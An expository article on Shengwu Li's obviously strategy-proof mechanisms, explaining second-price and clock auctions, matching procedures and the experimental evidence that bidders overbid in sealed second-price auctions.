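# Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms and whether bidders follow dominant strategies

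## Second-price auctions and the puzzle of untruthful bids

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into an outcome, such as who gets an item and who pays what. Auctions are mechanisms, as are the procedures cities use to assign pupils to schools. A designer usually starts from a choice rule, which specifies the outcome the mechanism should produce given participants' true preferences, such as selling a painting to whoever values it most. But only the participants know their preferences, and some of them may do better by misstating them. A strategy-proof mechanism removes that motive by giving every participant, whatever their preferences, a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other no matter what the other participants do.

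Experiments since the 1980s have found that many people do not play their dominant strategy even in strategy-proof mechanisms, and that they make mistakes far more often in some of these mechanisms than in others. Shengwu Li (2015) proposed obvious strategy-proofness in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* to distinguish the easy mechanisms from the hard ones. A comparison of two ways of selling a single item prompted the idea.

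### Why a truthful bid is dominant

Suppose that each bidder has a private value for the item, meaning that they know what it is worth to them and that nothing other bidders know would change that value. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey set out the theory of this auction in 1961, although stamp dealers had used the format as early as 1893, as Li (2024) recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*. Vickrey argued for it on the grounds that bidders need only work out what the item is worth to them and can ignore their rivals.

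A bidder who values the item at $10 might consider bidding $11. The result depends on the highest rival bid, which the bidder cannot see or change.

- If the highest rival bid is below $10, say $7, then $10 and $11 both win, and both cost $7. The profit is $3 either way.
- If it lies between $10 and $11, say $10.60, a bid of $10 loses and the profit is zero. A bid of $11 wins an item worth $10 at a price of $10.60, a loss of 60 cents.
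- If it is above $11, both bids lose and the profit is zero.

The extra dollar therefore raises the chance of winning only when winning means a loss. A bid of $9 has the opposite problem, because it can lose an auction that would have been profitable to win. When the highest rival bid is below $9, bids of $9 and $10 both win at the same price, and when it is above $10, both lose. When it is in between, at $9.40 for instance, the truthful bid earns 60 cents and the bid of $9 earns nothing. Ties at $10 don't change the argument, since the bidder makes zero profit whether they win or lose.

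If a bidder with value v faces a highest rival bid of h, winning yields v − h and losing yields 0. The bid only determines which of the two the bidder gets. A bid of v wins when v − h is positive and loses when it is negative, so no other bid can do better. This holds for every value, regardless of the bidder's beliefs about rivals or attitude to risk, so the second-price auction is strategy-proof. The proof does assume that bidders care only about their own profit and do not collude.

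The price rule makes this possible. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bid, a truthful bid guarantees a profit of zero. To profit, bidders must bid less than their values, and how much less depends on what the others will do.

### The same auction on a clock

In a clock auction, the price rises step by step and bidders choose when to leave for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the next-to-last bidder dropped out. A bidder who values the item at $10 should stay while the price is below $10 and leave when it reaches $10. Leaving earlier gives up a possible profit, and staying longer can only lead to a loss.

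Suppose each bidder in the clock auction writes an exit price on a card before the clock starts and then sticks to it. The bidder with the highest price wins and pays the second-highest price, just as in a second-price auction with the cards as sealed bids. Economists call two such games strategically equivalent because the same choices lead to the same outcomes.

The equivalence between clock and sealed-bid second-price auctions has two limits. First, unlike sealed bidders, clock bidders can watch others leave and react. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) therefore calls the equivalence weaker than that between some other pairs of auctions, and Li's version of the claim covers only bidders who pick a cut-off price. With private values, bidders lose nothing from this restriction, since leaving when the price reaches one's value is a best reply to anything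 rivals do. Second, bidders must know their own values. If the item is a drilling right of unknown yield, or a painting the buyer hopes to resell, a rival's early exit gives the other bidders information about the item's worth, and the two auctions can then produce different prices.

Standard game theory describes a game by its strategies and the payoffs they produce. Described this way, the private-value clock auction and the second-price auction are the same game. The theory therefore predicts that in both auctions bidders will be truthful, the item will go to the bidder who values it most, and the price will equal the second-highest value.

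### Matching without money

Strategy-proofness matters just as much when no one pays. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each need a place at one of three schools, Hill, Park and Lake, each of which has one place. Ann's true order of preference is Hill, Park, Lake. Ben's is Hill, Lake, Park, and Cara's is Park, Lake, Hill.

Serial dictatorship assigns each participant, in priority order, their favourite among the objects left. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are assigned schools in that order and all rank truthfully. Ann gets Hill, Ben gets Lake because Hill is taken, and Cara gets Park. Ben cannot gain from a false ranking, because Ann's choice alone determines which schools remain when his turn comes, and his list is used only to pick one of them. If he had ranked Park above Lake, he would have been assigned the school he likes least. The same reasoning holds at every place in the order, so truthful ranking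 is a dominant strategy.

Serial dictatorship ignores the schools' preferences. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley 2013, a reprint of their 1962 article) describes deferred acceptance, which takes those preferences into account. Applicants apply to the schools on their lists in order, moving to the next when rejected. Schools provisionally hold their best applicants, and the procedure ends when no one is rejected. Suppose Hill ranks Ben above Ann, and Park ranks Ann above Cara. The procedure then runs as follows.

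1. Ann and Ben apply to Hill, and Cara applies to Park. Hill holds Ben and rejects Ann. Park holds Cara.
2. Ann applies to Park, which holds her and rejects Cara.
3. Cara applies to Lake, which holds her. Everyone now has a place, and the places become final.

Ann lost nothing by applying to Hill first. If the schools had made final decisions in every round, Cara would already have taken Park and Ann would have ended up at Lake, so Ann would have had reason to rank Park first. Because acceptances were provisional, she had no such reason. Given the other two lists, no ranking could have gotten Ann into Hill, and her true ranking got her into Park, which she preferred to Lake, the only other school she could have gotten into. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that truthful ranking is always a dominant strategy for the side that applies.

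The side that receives the applications has no such guarantee. Gale and Shapley give a marriage example with three men and three women in which each man's favourite ranks him last. If the men propose, every man gets his favourite and every woman gets her last choice. But if one woman refuses everyone except her own favourite, the man she turns away proposes elsewhere and displaces another, and the displacements continue until all three women are paired with their first choices. Deferred acceptance is therefore strategy-proof only for the applicants. This matters in practice because labour-market clearinghouses in several countries use versions of the procedure, and Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, reports that Boston and New York City adopted it for school choice.

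### The early experiments

In most real auctions, an observer cannot tell whether a bid is truthful, because only the bidder knows how much they value the item. Experimenters solve this problem by assigning the values themselves. Each subject learns what a fictitious item is worth to them in dollars, and the winner receives that sum in cash minus the price.

*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) used this method to compare the two formats. The subjects' values were affiliated, meaning that a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely, but each subject knew their own value exactly, so truthful bidding remained dominant. EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction* describes procedures that left little room for confusion about the rules. In the second-price sessions,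 the experimenter collected the bids, wrote them on a blackboard in descending order and worked out the winner's profit in front of everyone. In the clock sessions, the price rose by small steps at fixed intervals, bidders who left could not return, and the subjects always knew how many bidders remained.

Subjects played 30 rounds of one format or the other. In the clock auctions they settled into truthful play after a few rounds. Li reports that the price equalled the second-highest value in 76 per cent of clock auctions, but in no more than 20 per cent of second-price auctions. Second-price auction prices stayed above the predicted level to the end, so lack of practice is a poor explanation.

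Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, looked at individual bids in more detail. Their subjects, business and economics students at the University of Houston, drew values at random between $0 and $28.30 and bid in groups of five or ten. Counting any bid within five cents of value as truthful, the second-price bids divided like this:

| Bidders | Above value | At value | Below value |
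|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 67.2% | 27.0% | 5.7% |
| Ten | 57.9% | 32.5% | 9.6% |

The overwhelming majority of errors are bids above value, whereas careless arithmetic or random slips would have scattered bids on both sides of it. Subjects seem to have added a roughly constant markup to whatever value they drew. The pooled estimate of this markup is about a dollar, though Kagel and Levin warn that the size of such estimates depends heavily on which data are included. Some earlier second-price experiments had reported convergence to truthful bidding, but they had forbidden bids above value, the mistake most people make.

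Kagel and Levin's subjects did move their bids in the right direction when the rules changed. In first-price auctions, about 90 per cent of bids were below value. In third-price auctions, a format invented for the laboratory, theory calls for bids above value, and over 80 per cent were. The errors in second-price auctions were also moderate in size. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs bid distributions from Kagel and Levin's published statistics and estimates that the average distance from the theoretical bid was 5.6 per cent in the second-price auction and 24.8 per cent in the first-price auction. Some of the first-price gap may reflect risk aversion, which theory allows for in that format. In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is optimal whatever one's attitude to risk, so any other bid is a mistake.

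Kagel and Levin offer two reasons why subjects keep bidding above their value. First, to see the dominant strategy, bidders must ask what they gain by bidding above their value *and winning*, compared with bidding their value, and subjects apparently do not think to ask this. Levin and colleagues had made a similar point in 1987, writing that the futility of a modest overbid is "far from obvious from the sealed bid procedure". Second, the feedback is weak. With five bidders, a subject who won lost money only about a quarter of the time, and the overall chance of a loss in any round was about 5 per cent. Most wins were profitable, which seemed to confirm that bidding high is a cheap way to win more often. Kagel and Levin found no sign that subjects switched to truthful bidding after a loss, and only 2 of 21 subjects played the dominant strategy exactly over the last five or more rounds. In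 the clock auction, by contrast, anyone who wins at a price above their value loses money every time.

Later work has found the same contrast. Harstad (2001), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, describes substantial and persistent overbidding in second-price auctions, even among subjects with prior experience, while bidding in rising-price auctions stays largely in line with the theory.

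### What misbidding costs

The designer wants the item to go to the person who values it most, but when bidders add different markups, someone else may bid highest. In the 1993 sessions, the person with the highest value won only 79 per cent of the second-price auctions. Overbidding also raises prices, which helps the seller at the bidders' expense, so a seller interested only in revenue might not object. Li and Piotr Dworczak have argued formally that a designer who faces unsophisticated participants can sometimes profit from a complex mechanism that confuses them.

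Other losses fall on the participants. Li lists the usual reasons for wanting dominant strategies: they save people the effort of working out what to do, protect them from strategic errors, and make it pointless to spy on rivals. Nearly all of these benefits depend on participants understanding that they have a dominant strategy. Families who don't realize a truthful ranking is safe will keep guessing which schools are too popular to list first, and those who guess badly will do worse than those who guess well.

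Designers also cannot count on practice to fix the problem. Many people go through a school-choice procedure or a high-stakes auction only once, and the laboratory subjects were still overbidding after 30 rounds. Telling participants that honesty is safe may not convince them, because such assurances have sometimes been false. The clearinghouse that places American medical graduates in their first jobs once told applicants that its algorithm rewarded truthful rankings, while it was using the version of deferred acceptance in which hospitals propose. When Google began selling advertising by auction, it also wrongly promoted its format as strategy-proof. Li believes both claims were honest mistakes, but they still gave participants good reason to want to see the incentive for themselves.

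## When a dominant strategy is obvious

Under Li's definition, whether a strategy is obviously dominant depends on when participants act and what they know at that moment, as well as on strategies and payoffs. The definition therefore distinguishes the clock auction from the second-price auction.

### Game trees and points of departure

Game theorists record this information in a game tree, which starts from one opening position and branches at every move until each branch ends in an outcome. Most moves are participants' choices, but some are chance events, such as the random draw that sets the priority order in some serial dictatorships.

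A player who must act often cannot tell exactly which position the game has reached. An information set groups together all the positions that look the same to that player. A bidder in a second-price auction has only one information set, when they submit their bid, and it covers every combination of bids their rivals might submit. A bidder in a clock auction has many, one for each combination of a price at which they might still be bidding and the exits they might have seen by then. A strategy specifies an action at each of the player's information sets.

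Li assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done, and that the number of moves in the game is limited. Golowich and Li (2021), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, note that without such a limit the definition has problems when players could prolong the game forever.

For two strategies S and S′ of the same player, an information set is an earliest point of departure if S and S′ prescribe different actions there and play can reach it under each of them. Suppose the price in a clock auction rises a dollar at a time, S is the plan to leave at $10, and S′ is the plan to leave at $7. The earliest point of departure is the price of $7. Later prices do not qualify, whatever S′ prescribes there, because a bidder who follows S′ has already left.

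Two strategies can have several earliest points of departure. If S′ is instead the plan to leave as soon as any rival does, it may first differ from S at $3 in one auction and at $8 in another, depending on when the first rival leaves, and both points count.

### The worst case against the best case

A strategy S is obviously dominant if, for every alternative S′ and at every earliest point of departure between them,

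sup u(S′, r′, c′, h′) ≤ inf u(S, r, c, h).

Here u is the player's payoff, r and r′ are strategies the rivals might follow, c and c′ are results of chance moves, and h and h′ are positions in the information set. The supremum (sup) is the best payoff over all combinations of r′, c′ and h′, and the infimum (inf) is the worst payoff over all combinations of r, c and h. In words, the worst payoff from keeping to S must be at least as good as the best payoff from switching to S′ at that point. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever their preferences.

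Obvious dominance is a demanding condition because it allows the rivals to behave differently under the two strategies being compared. To check ordinary dominance, a player fixes what the rivals do, compares S with S′, and repeats the comparison for everything else the rivals might do. Obvious dominance instead compares the worst outcome the rivals could cause if the player follows S with the best they could cause if the player departs from it. Golowich and Li restate the condition as a requirement that no outcome that can follow a departure is better than any outcome that can follow truthful play. An obviously dominant strategy is therefore always dominant, but many dominant strategies are not obviously dominant.

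Obvious dominance treats chance moves the same way as rivals' moves. For example, a bidder in a first-price auction might face only a computer that draws its bids at random with known odds. Ordinary dominance averages over chance, and there are no rival strategies to consider, so the bid with the highest average payoff is dominant. If that bid is $7 for an item worth $10, it is still not obviously dominant, because the bidder might lose with $7 and win with $8.

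### The bidder with a value of $10

Suppose the minimum bid is $2 and the clock, if the seller uses one, also starts at $2. The table shows what the inequality requires for a bidder who values the item at $10.

| Decision | Worst result of truthful bidding | Best result of departing | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction: $10 or $11 | Bid $10 and lose: $0 | Bid $11 and win at $2: $8 | No |
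| Second-price auction: $10 or $9 | Bid $10 and lose: $0 | Bid $9 and win at $2: $8 | No |
| Clock at $6: stay or leave | Stay until $10 and lose: $0 | Leave now: $0 | Yes |
| Clock at $12: leave or stay | Leave now: $0 | Stay for a while and lose: $0 | Yes |

In the second-price auction, the two results in each row could never occur against the same rival bids. If a bidder wins at $2, no rival bid more than $2, so the truthful bid would also have won at $2. If a bidder loses with a bid of $10, some rival bid at least $10. A bidder who keeps track of these links can see that $10 is the best bid, but the inequality doesn't include these links.

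Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, counts the cases such a bidder must work through in a small version of the auction. Bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, a tie means no sale, and the bidder's value is $3.50, so $4 is a dominant bid. Comparing $4 with $7 takes three cases, one each for a highest rival bid of $4, $5 or $6.

In an ascending clock auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 and stays in at $6, planning to leave at $10, will either win at a price between $6 and $10 or lose and pay nothing. Their payoff cannot fall below zero, which is what they would get by leaving now. The same holds at every price below $10. Above $10, leaving still brings zero, while staying can bring a loss but never a profit. A truthful bidder faces a price above $10 only if the clock opens there or jumps over $10. Because a bidder can only stay or leave at any price,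 these comparisons cover every alternative strategy.

Simultaneous exits could complicate the argument, so Li models the clock as a cycle through the remaining bidders in a fixed order. On each turn, one bidder either raises their bid by a dollar or leaves for good.

The comparison must take place at the point of departure. If the bidder compared strategies when the clock opened at $2, truthful bidding would not be obviously dominant, because a plan to stay until $15 might win at $2, for a profit of $8, while the truthful plan might win nothing. But the two plans prescribe the same actions until the price reaches $10, and by then the bidder can no longer win at $2.

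### Ranked lists and picking in turn

Serial dictatorship also has an obvious and a non-obvious form. Suppose four players are competing for four prizes of $1.25, $1.00, $0.50 and $0.25. In the list version, the players submit rankings of the prizes without knowing their place in the priority order.

A player might be tempted to list the $1.00 prize above the $1.25 prize. With a truthful list, the player might come third, after the others have taken both of those prizes, and receive $0.50. If the player swaps the two, the player might receive $1.00. The truthful list is therefore not obviously dominant, because the best result of swapping is better than the worst result of ranking truthfully.

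The swap is still a mistake. It changes the result only if both top prizes remain when the player's turn comes, and then it costs the player 25 cents.

In the other version, the players take turns, see which prizes remain and pick one. Suppose that only the $1.00 and $0.25 prizes remain on a player's turn. Picking a prize guarantees that prize, so the worst and best cases of each choice are the same, and the player only has to compare $1.00 with $0.25.

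A truthful list is obviously dominant for someone who knows they are first in line. In the earlier example with three schools, Ann had first choice, so a list with Hill at the top was certain to get her into Hill. Ben, who came second, wanted Hill most and Lake next. His truthful list might get him only Lake, if Ann took Hill, while a list with Lake above Hill might get him into Hill, if Ann took Lake. The truthful list is therefore not obviously dominant for Ben, although it is still a dominant strategy for him.

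### Why the order of moves matters

The list and turn-taking versions carry out one choice rule, and the second-price and clock auctions carry out another. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, accordingly describe ordinary strategy-proofness as a property of the choice rule and obvious strategy-proofness as a property of the mechanism that carries it out.

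Ordinary strategy-proofness is a property of the choice rule because of the revelation principle. Any mechanism in which everyone has a dominant strategy can be converted into a direct mechanism, in which participants only report their preferences. Each participant gets a proxy, who asks for their preferences and then plays the strategy that is dominant for someone with those preferences. Participants cannot gain by lying, because a lie only leads the proxy to play some other strategy from the original mechanism, and no other strategy there was better. Honesty is therefore dominant in the direct mechanism, so a designer can find out whether a choice rule has any strategy-proof mechanism by checking only the direct one.

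The same conversion can remove obvious dominance. If bidders in a clock auction report their values to proxies, the auction becomes a second-price auction, as it did when they wrote exit prices on cards. Strategies that would have diverged at some price during the clock auction now diverge when the bidder reports a value, before the bidder has learned anything about the rivals and while winning at $2 is still possible.

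*A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* (Mackenzie, 2018) lists other choice rules that have an obviously strategy-proof mechanism but whose direct mechanism is not obviously strategy-proof. They include some rules for assigning objects, some voting rules, and deferred acceptance when the participants on one side have very similar preferences.

Making people act in turn does not by itself make a mechanism obvious. If the bidders in a second-price auction announced their bids aloud, one after another, truthful bidding would no longer be dominant even in the ordinary sense. A later bidder might plan to bid $9.90 if the opening bidder says $10, and $2 if the opening bidder says $11. Against this rival, an opening bidder who values the item at $10 earns 10 cents by bidding $10 and $8 by bidding $11.

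This example suggests a close link between the two properties. When everyone hears everything, rivals can respond one way to a truthful announcement and another way to a false one. A single plan by the rivals can therefore produce both the worst case after the truth and the best case after a lie, so a strategy that is dominant against every such plan must also pass the comparison of worst with best. Mackenzie proves more generally that a choice rule without a random element has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism if and only if it has an ordinarily strategy-proof one in which participants take turns making public announcements about their preferences.

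### The pruning principle

Without the revelation principle, a designer who wants an obviously strategy-proof mechanism has to consider every possible game tree for the choice rule. Golowich and Li point out that the number of these trees grows exponentially with the number of preferences a participant might have.

Li offers a weaker substitute, the pruning principle. When all participants in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism follow their obviously dominant strategies, play may never reach some positions, whatever the participants' preferences and the chance moves. Under this principle, deleting those positions leaves a mechanism that carries out the same choice rule and is still obviously strategy-proof.

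Deleting these positions preserves the choice rule because participants who follow their strategies never reach them. It also preserves the incentives. Every departure that remains in the smaller tree was available at the same point in the original tree, and deleting positions can remove possible outcomes but cannot add new ones. The best outcome from departing therefore cannot improve, and the worst outcome from following the prescribed strategy cannot get worse, so the inequality still holds.

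The clock in Li's laboratory auctions, for example, could run up to $150, although no subject's value could exceed $130. Pruning would remove the prices above $130. In a pruned tree, every available action is one that a participant with some possible preferences would truthfully take, so participants can depart from their own strategy only by acting like someone with different preferences. Pruning makes it much easier to prove what obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can and cannot do, and Li uses it to show that, in a broad class of sales, all such mechanisms are variants of the clock auction.

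Later authors have narrowed the search further. Mackenzie shows that a designer can restrict attention to mechanisms in which participants take turns making public announcements, with a random choice among such mechanisms at the start if the choice rule involves chance. Bade and Gonczarowski also require that no one move twice in a row or face a choice with only one option. They call these gradual revelation mechanisms because each choice narrows the range of preferences a participant might have. For instance, a clock bidder who stays in at $6 reveals a value above $6. All of these results still leave a class of mechanisms to search, whereas the original revelation principle leaves only one.

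### Coalitions

Obvious strategy-proofness also gives some protection against collusion. A mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof if no group of participants can depart from their truthful strategies together and all end up strictly better off. Li proves that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism has this property, using a short argument he credits to the economist Ilya Segal.

1. Suppose that some coalition could all gain by departing from the truth. Hold fixed the behaviour of everyone outside the coalition and the results of all chance moves, and compare the run of play in which the coalition is truthful with the run in which it carries out its plan.
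2. The two runs are identical until some member, say Dana, becomes the first to act differently. Her truthful strategy and her planned strategy both lead to this information set, so it is an earliest point of departure.
3. From there, the truthful run shows one possible result of Dana's truthful strategy, and the planned run shows one possible result of departing. Dana strictly prefers the planned run, because every member of the coalition gains.
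4. The best result of departing is therefore better than the worst result of truthful play, so Dana's truthful strategy is not obviously dominant and the mechanism is not obviously strategy-proof.

A coalition can consist of one person, so the argument also confirms that obvious strategy-proofness implies ordinary strategy-proofness.

Ordinary strategy-proofness gives no such protection to groups. Suppose three neighbours must decide whether to build a playground. Two would each gain $10 from it and the third would lose $15. The neighbours report their gains and losses, and the town builds the playground if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the others. This is called the pivotal mechanism, and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in it. If everyone is truthful, the total is $5 and the town builds. If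 either supporter were left out, the total would be −$5, so each supporter pays $5 and has a net gain of $5.

If both supporters claim a gain of $20, however, the total stays positive without either one's report. Neither report alone changes the decision, so neither supporter pays and both keep the full $10. Because the two supporters could always act as if the playground were worth $20 to each of them, Li's result implies that no mechanism with these outcomes and payments can be obviously strategy-proof, however the designer arranges the moves.

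A weakly group strategy-proof mechanism need not be obviously strategy-proof. A second-price auction is weakly group strategy-proof because at most one member of a coalition can win and the others get nothing, so no two bidders can both strictly gain by misbidding together. But it is not obviously strategy-proof.

This protection is limited in a clock auction as well. Suppose the last two bidders have values of $10 and $8 and the price stands at $3. If the bidder with the lower value leaves at once, the other pays $3 instead of $8, and the loser is no worse off. Only one of the two gains, so weak group strategy-proofness does not rule this out. If the winner later gives the loser $2, both gain. Li's model excludes such side payments by assuming that the participants have no dealings outside the mechanism.

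## Why agents with limited reasoning could find these strategies

Li defines obvious dominance in terms of game trees and payoffs, not how people think, so Li also needs premises about the participants to predict that they will play truthfully.

1. Whenever they have to act, participants know which outcomes could follow from each plan open to them.
2. If the worst outcome of one plan is at least as good as the best outcome of every plan that starts differently, they choose that plan.
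3. The truthful plan is among the plans they consider.

Participants who meet all three conditions will play truthfully in any obviously strategy-proof mechanism. They do not need contingent reasoning, the case-by-case comparison used to check ordinary dominance. Participants who are good at contingent reasoning will also play truthfully, so the prediction does not depend on people being bad at it. Difficulty with contingent reasoning matters for the other half of Li's claim, that strategy-proofness alone is often not enough.

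### Games that look the same

Li illustrates the weakness with two small games. In both, Agent 1 chooses L or R while Agent 2 chooses l or r, and neither sees the other's choice. Agent 1 likes outcome A best, then B, then C, then D.

| Agent 1's choice | Game (i), against l | Game (i), against r | Game (ii), against l | Game (ii), against r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | A | C | A | C |
| R | B | D | D | B |

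In game (i), L is a dominant strategy for Agent 1 because A is better than B and C is better than D. In game (ii), L is not dominant, because against r it yields C, while R yields B, which is better. In both games, L can lead to A or C, and R can lead to B or D. If this is all Agent 1 knows, the games look the same, so Agent 1 cannot tell that L is dominant in game (i).

Li extends the idea to mechanisms of any size. An agent's experience is the sequence of information sets at which the agent has acted, together with the action taken at each. Two mechanisms are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent's information sets and actions in one can be paired with those in the other so that the same experiences are possible in both and the same outcomes might follow each experience. The two mechanisms can still differ in anything the agent does not see, including who the rivals are and how their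 choices affect the result.

Li's first theorem is that a strategy is obviously dominant in a mechanism if and only if it is dominant in every mechanism that the agent cannot distinguish from it.

The second-price auction fails this test because one of its lookalikes is the third-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid. In either auction, someone who bids $11 will win and pay at most $11, or lose and pay nothing. A bidder who understands only that much cannot tell the two apart. Suppose the bidder values the item at $10 and the two highest rival bids are $10.60 and $7. In the third-price auction, a bid of $11 wins at $7, for a profit of $3, while a bid of $10 loses. In the second-price auction, a bid of $11 wins at $10.60, for a loss of 60 cents. A bidder who mistakes the second-price auction for a third-price auction may therefore have reason to overbid. An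 obviously dominant strategy remains a best response even for a bidder who mistakes the mechanism for one of its lookalikes.

Li's agents misunderstand the game itself, whereas most behavioural models of games place the mistake in players' beliefs about their rivals. In level-k models, players understand the rules but assume that their rivals think fewer steps ahead than they do. In cursed equilibrium, they underestimate how much their rivals' actions depend on what those rivals know. Neither error can explain overbidding in a second-price auction, because a dominant strategy is a best response to any belief about rivals. The only exceptions are the "level-0" players in level-k models, who might overbid because they do not respond to beliefs at all.

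The theorem is useful in practice when the rules are too complicated to check. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission sold $19.8 billion of spectrum rights, some of which it first had to buy back from television stations. It made each station a series of falling offers, and the owner could leave the auction at any point and keep broadcasting. Before lowering an offer, the Commission's software had to check whether the stations that remained on the air could share the channels without interference, a problem involving up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million potential conflicts. Li observes that most bidders lacked the computing power to verify this software. They did not need to verify it, because whatever the software did with the other stations, an owner did best to stay in the auction while the offer exceeded the value of remaining on the air and to leave once it fell below that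 value.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose first that a strategy is not obviously dominant. Li shows how to build a lookalike in which it is not dominant. Take the bidder with a value of $10 in a second-price auction with a minimum bid of $2. A bid of $10 might lose, and a bid of $11 might win at $2. The lookalike can be a machine rigged to respond to a bid of $10 as if a rival had bid $12, so the bidder loses. It responds to any other bid as if the highest rival bid were $2, so the bidder wins at that price.

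Every result the machine produces could have come from a real second-price auction. To make the reverse true as well, the machine begins with a hidden chance move that has a tiny probability of starting the real auction. This makes the machine indistinguishable from the auction. With the machine, however, a bid of $11 almost always earns $8 and the truthful bid of $10 almost always earns nothing, so truthful bidding is not dominant.

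In longer games, the machine starts with the script of other participants' moves that makes departing turn out best. It follows this script until the player reaches the earliest point of departure, and continues with it if the player departs there. If the player keeps to the original strategy, the machine switches to the script that makes that strategy turn out worst. The player cannot notice the switch, because both scripts lead to the same information set.

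For the converse, suppose that a strategy S is not dominant in some lookalike. Then another strategy S′ earns more for some behaviour by the rivals and some result of the chance moves. The runs of play under S and S′ separate at the first point where the two strategies choose different actions. Because the mechanisms look alike, both outcomes are also possible from the corresponding point in the original mechanism. The best outcome of departing from S there is therefore better than the worst outcome of following it, so S is not obviously dominant.

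### What such an agent would choose

Li's theorem is about which strategies a limited agent could recognize as dominant. Zhang and Levin (2017), in *Bounded Rationality and Robust Mechanism Design*, instead use axioms about choice to derive which strategies such an agent would prefer.

Standard theories of choice under uncertainty describe everything outside a person's control as a state. In a mechanism, a state consists of the rivals' strategies and the results of chance moves. Under the usual monotonicity axiom, anyone who finds option f at least as good as option g in every state must prefer f or be indifferent. Zhang and Levin weaken this axiom. Their version applies only when every possible outcome of f is at least as good as every possible outcome of g. Combined with fairly standard axioms about consistency, it implies that a person values an option f by

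V(f) = α(f) × max u + (1 − α(f)) × min u.

Here max u and min u are the utilities of the best and worst outcomes that f might produce, and α(f) is a weight between 0 and 1. The probabilities of the states and the outcomes between the best and the worst don't affect the value of f. The weight can differ between options, so a person can be optimistic about one bid and pessimistic about another.

Zhang and Levin prove that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if everyone with preferences of this kind weakly prefers it to every departure. If the strategy is obviously dominant, this preference follows from the weakened axiom. If it is not, its worst outcome is worse than the best outcome of some departure, and someone who judges the strategy only by its worst outcome and the departure only by its best will depart.

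With a value of $10 and a minimum bid of $2, the best result of bidding either $10 or $11 is a profit of $8. The worst result is zero for a bid of $10 and a loss of about $1 for a bid of $11. Under the formula, a bidder who applies the same weight to both bids will therefore never prefer $11. Overbidding requires more optimism about the higher bid, which the axioms permit but do not predict. Obvious dominance can indicate where people might make mistakes, but it does not explain why Kagel and Levin's subjects mostly bid too high.

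Few people are likely to ignore the link between actions and circumstances altogether. Zhang and Levin's (2017) presentation of the same project, *Partition Obvious Preference and Mechanisms Design*, therefore allows people to sort the possible circumstances into groups and, within each group, compare one option's worst case with another's best case.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
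|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 20 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 25 | 22 | 10 | 20 |

D is better in every state. Someone who lumps all four states together cannot see this, because D might yield 10 and U might yield 20, but someone who separates states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4 can. In the first group D yields at least 22 and U at most 20, and in the second D yields at least 10 and U at most 8. With every state in its own group, the theory becomes ordinary expected utility. Zhang and Levin suggest that mechanisms with several steps help people who reason in coarse groups, and that how a designer presents a mechanism can affect which groups people form.

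### Experiments on contingent reasoning

The evidence that people find contingent reasoning hard comes largely from tasks simpler than auctions, in which experimenters could rule out other explanations. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, started from a game about buying a company. The company's value to its owner is a whole number from 0 to 100, each equally likely, and it is worth 1.5 times as much to the bidder. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any bid that at least matches it.

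A bidder who offers 60 loses 15 on average if the owner accepts. The owner accepts only if the company is worth at most 60 to its owner, so it is worth 30 to the owner on average and 45 to the bidder. The bidder loses a quarter of any accepted positive bid on average, so the best bid is zero. In earlier studies people typically bid between 50 and 75. Bids in that range look attractive because the average company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the bidder.

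One possible explanation was that bidders misjudged the owner. Charness and Levin removed the owner and showed 388 participants a screen of 100 face-down cards numbered 0 to 99. Participants entered a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's number, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. Average bids still ranged from 29 to 39 across versions of the task, and participants bid zero only 8 to 40 per cent of the time. More detailed instructions with worked examples reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

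A simpler version had 50 cards worth 0 and 50 worth 99. The only sensible bids were 0, which gains and loses nothing, and 99, which has an even chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. Participants rarely chose the pointless bids in between, but about half still bid high. When Charness and Levin presented the options to 86 other people as plain lotteries, with the gains, losses and odds written out, about 80 per cent chose correctly. The lottery format meant people did not have to work out what a successful bid implies. Because the right choice depends on the odds, the experiment tests contingent reasoning but not whether people recognize a dominant strategy.

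*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa 2012, published in 2014) came closer to that. In its voting experiment, a computer drew one ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. Each subject knew the mix of colours but did not see the ball. The subject voted Red or Blue alongside two computers that did see it. If the ball was red, both computers voted Red. If it was blue, each voted Blue with a known probability and Red otherwise, so only four situations were possible. The subject earned $2 if the majority named the right colour.

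| Ball | Computers' votes | Payment for voting Red | Payment for voting Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both Red | $2 | $2 |
| Blue | Both Red | $0 | $0 |
| Blue | One each | $0 | $2 |
| Blue | Both Blue | $2 | $2 |

Voting Blue is never worse than voting Red and sometimes better, even if nine of the ten balls are red, because the subject's vote matters only when the ball is blue. But a vote for Blue might earn nothing and a vote for Red might earn $2, so comparing Blue's worst case with Red's best case does not show that Blue is better. A second-price auction has the same structure.

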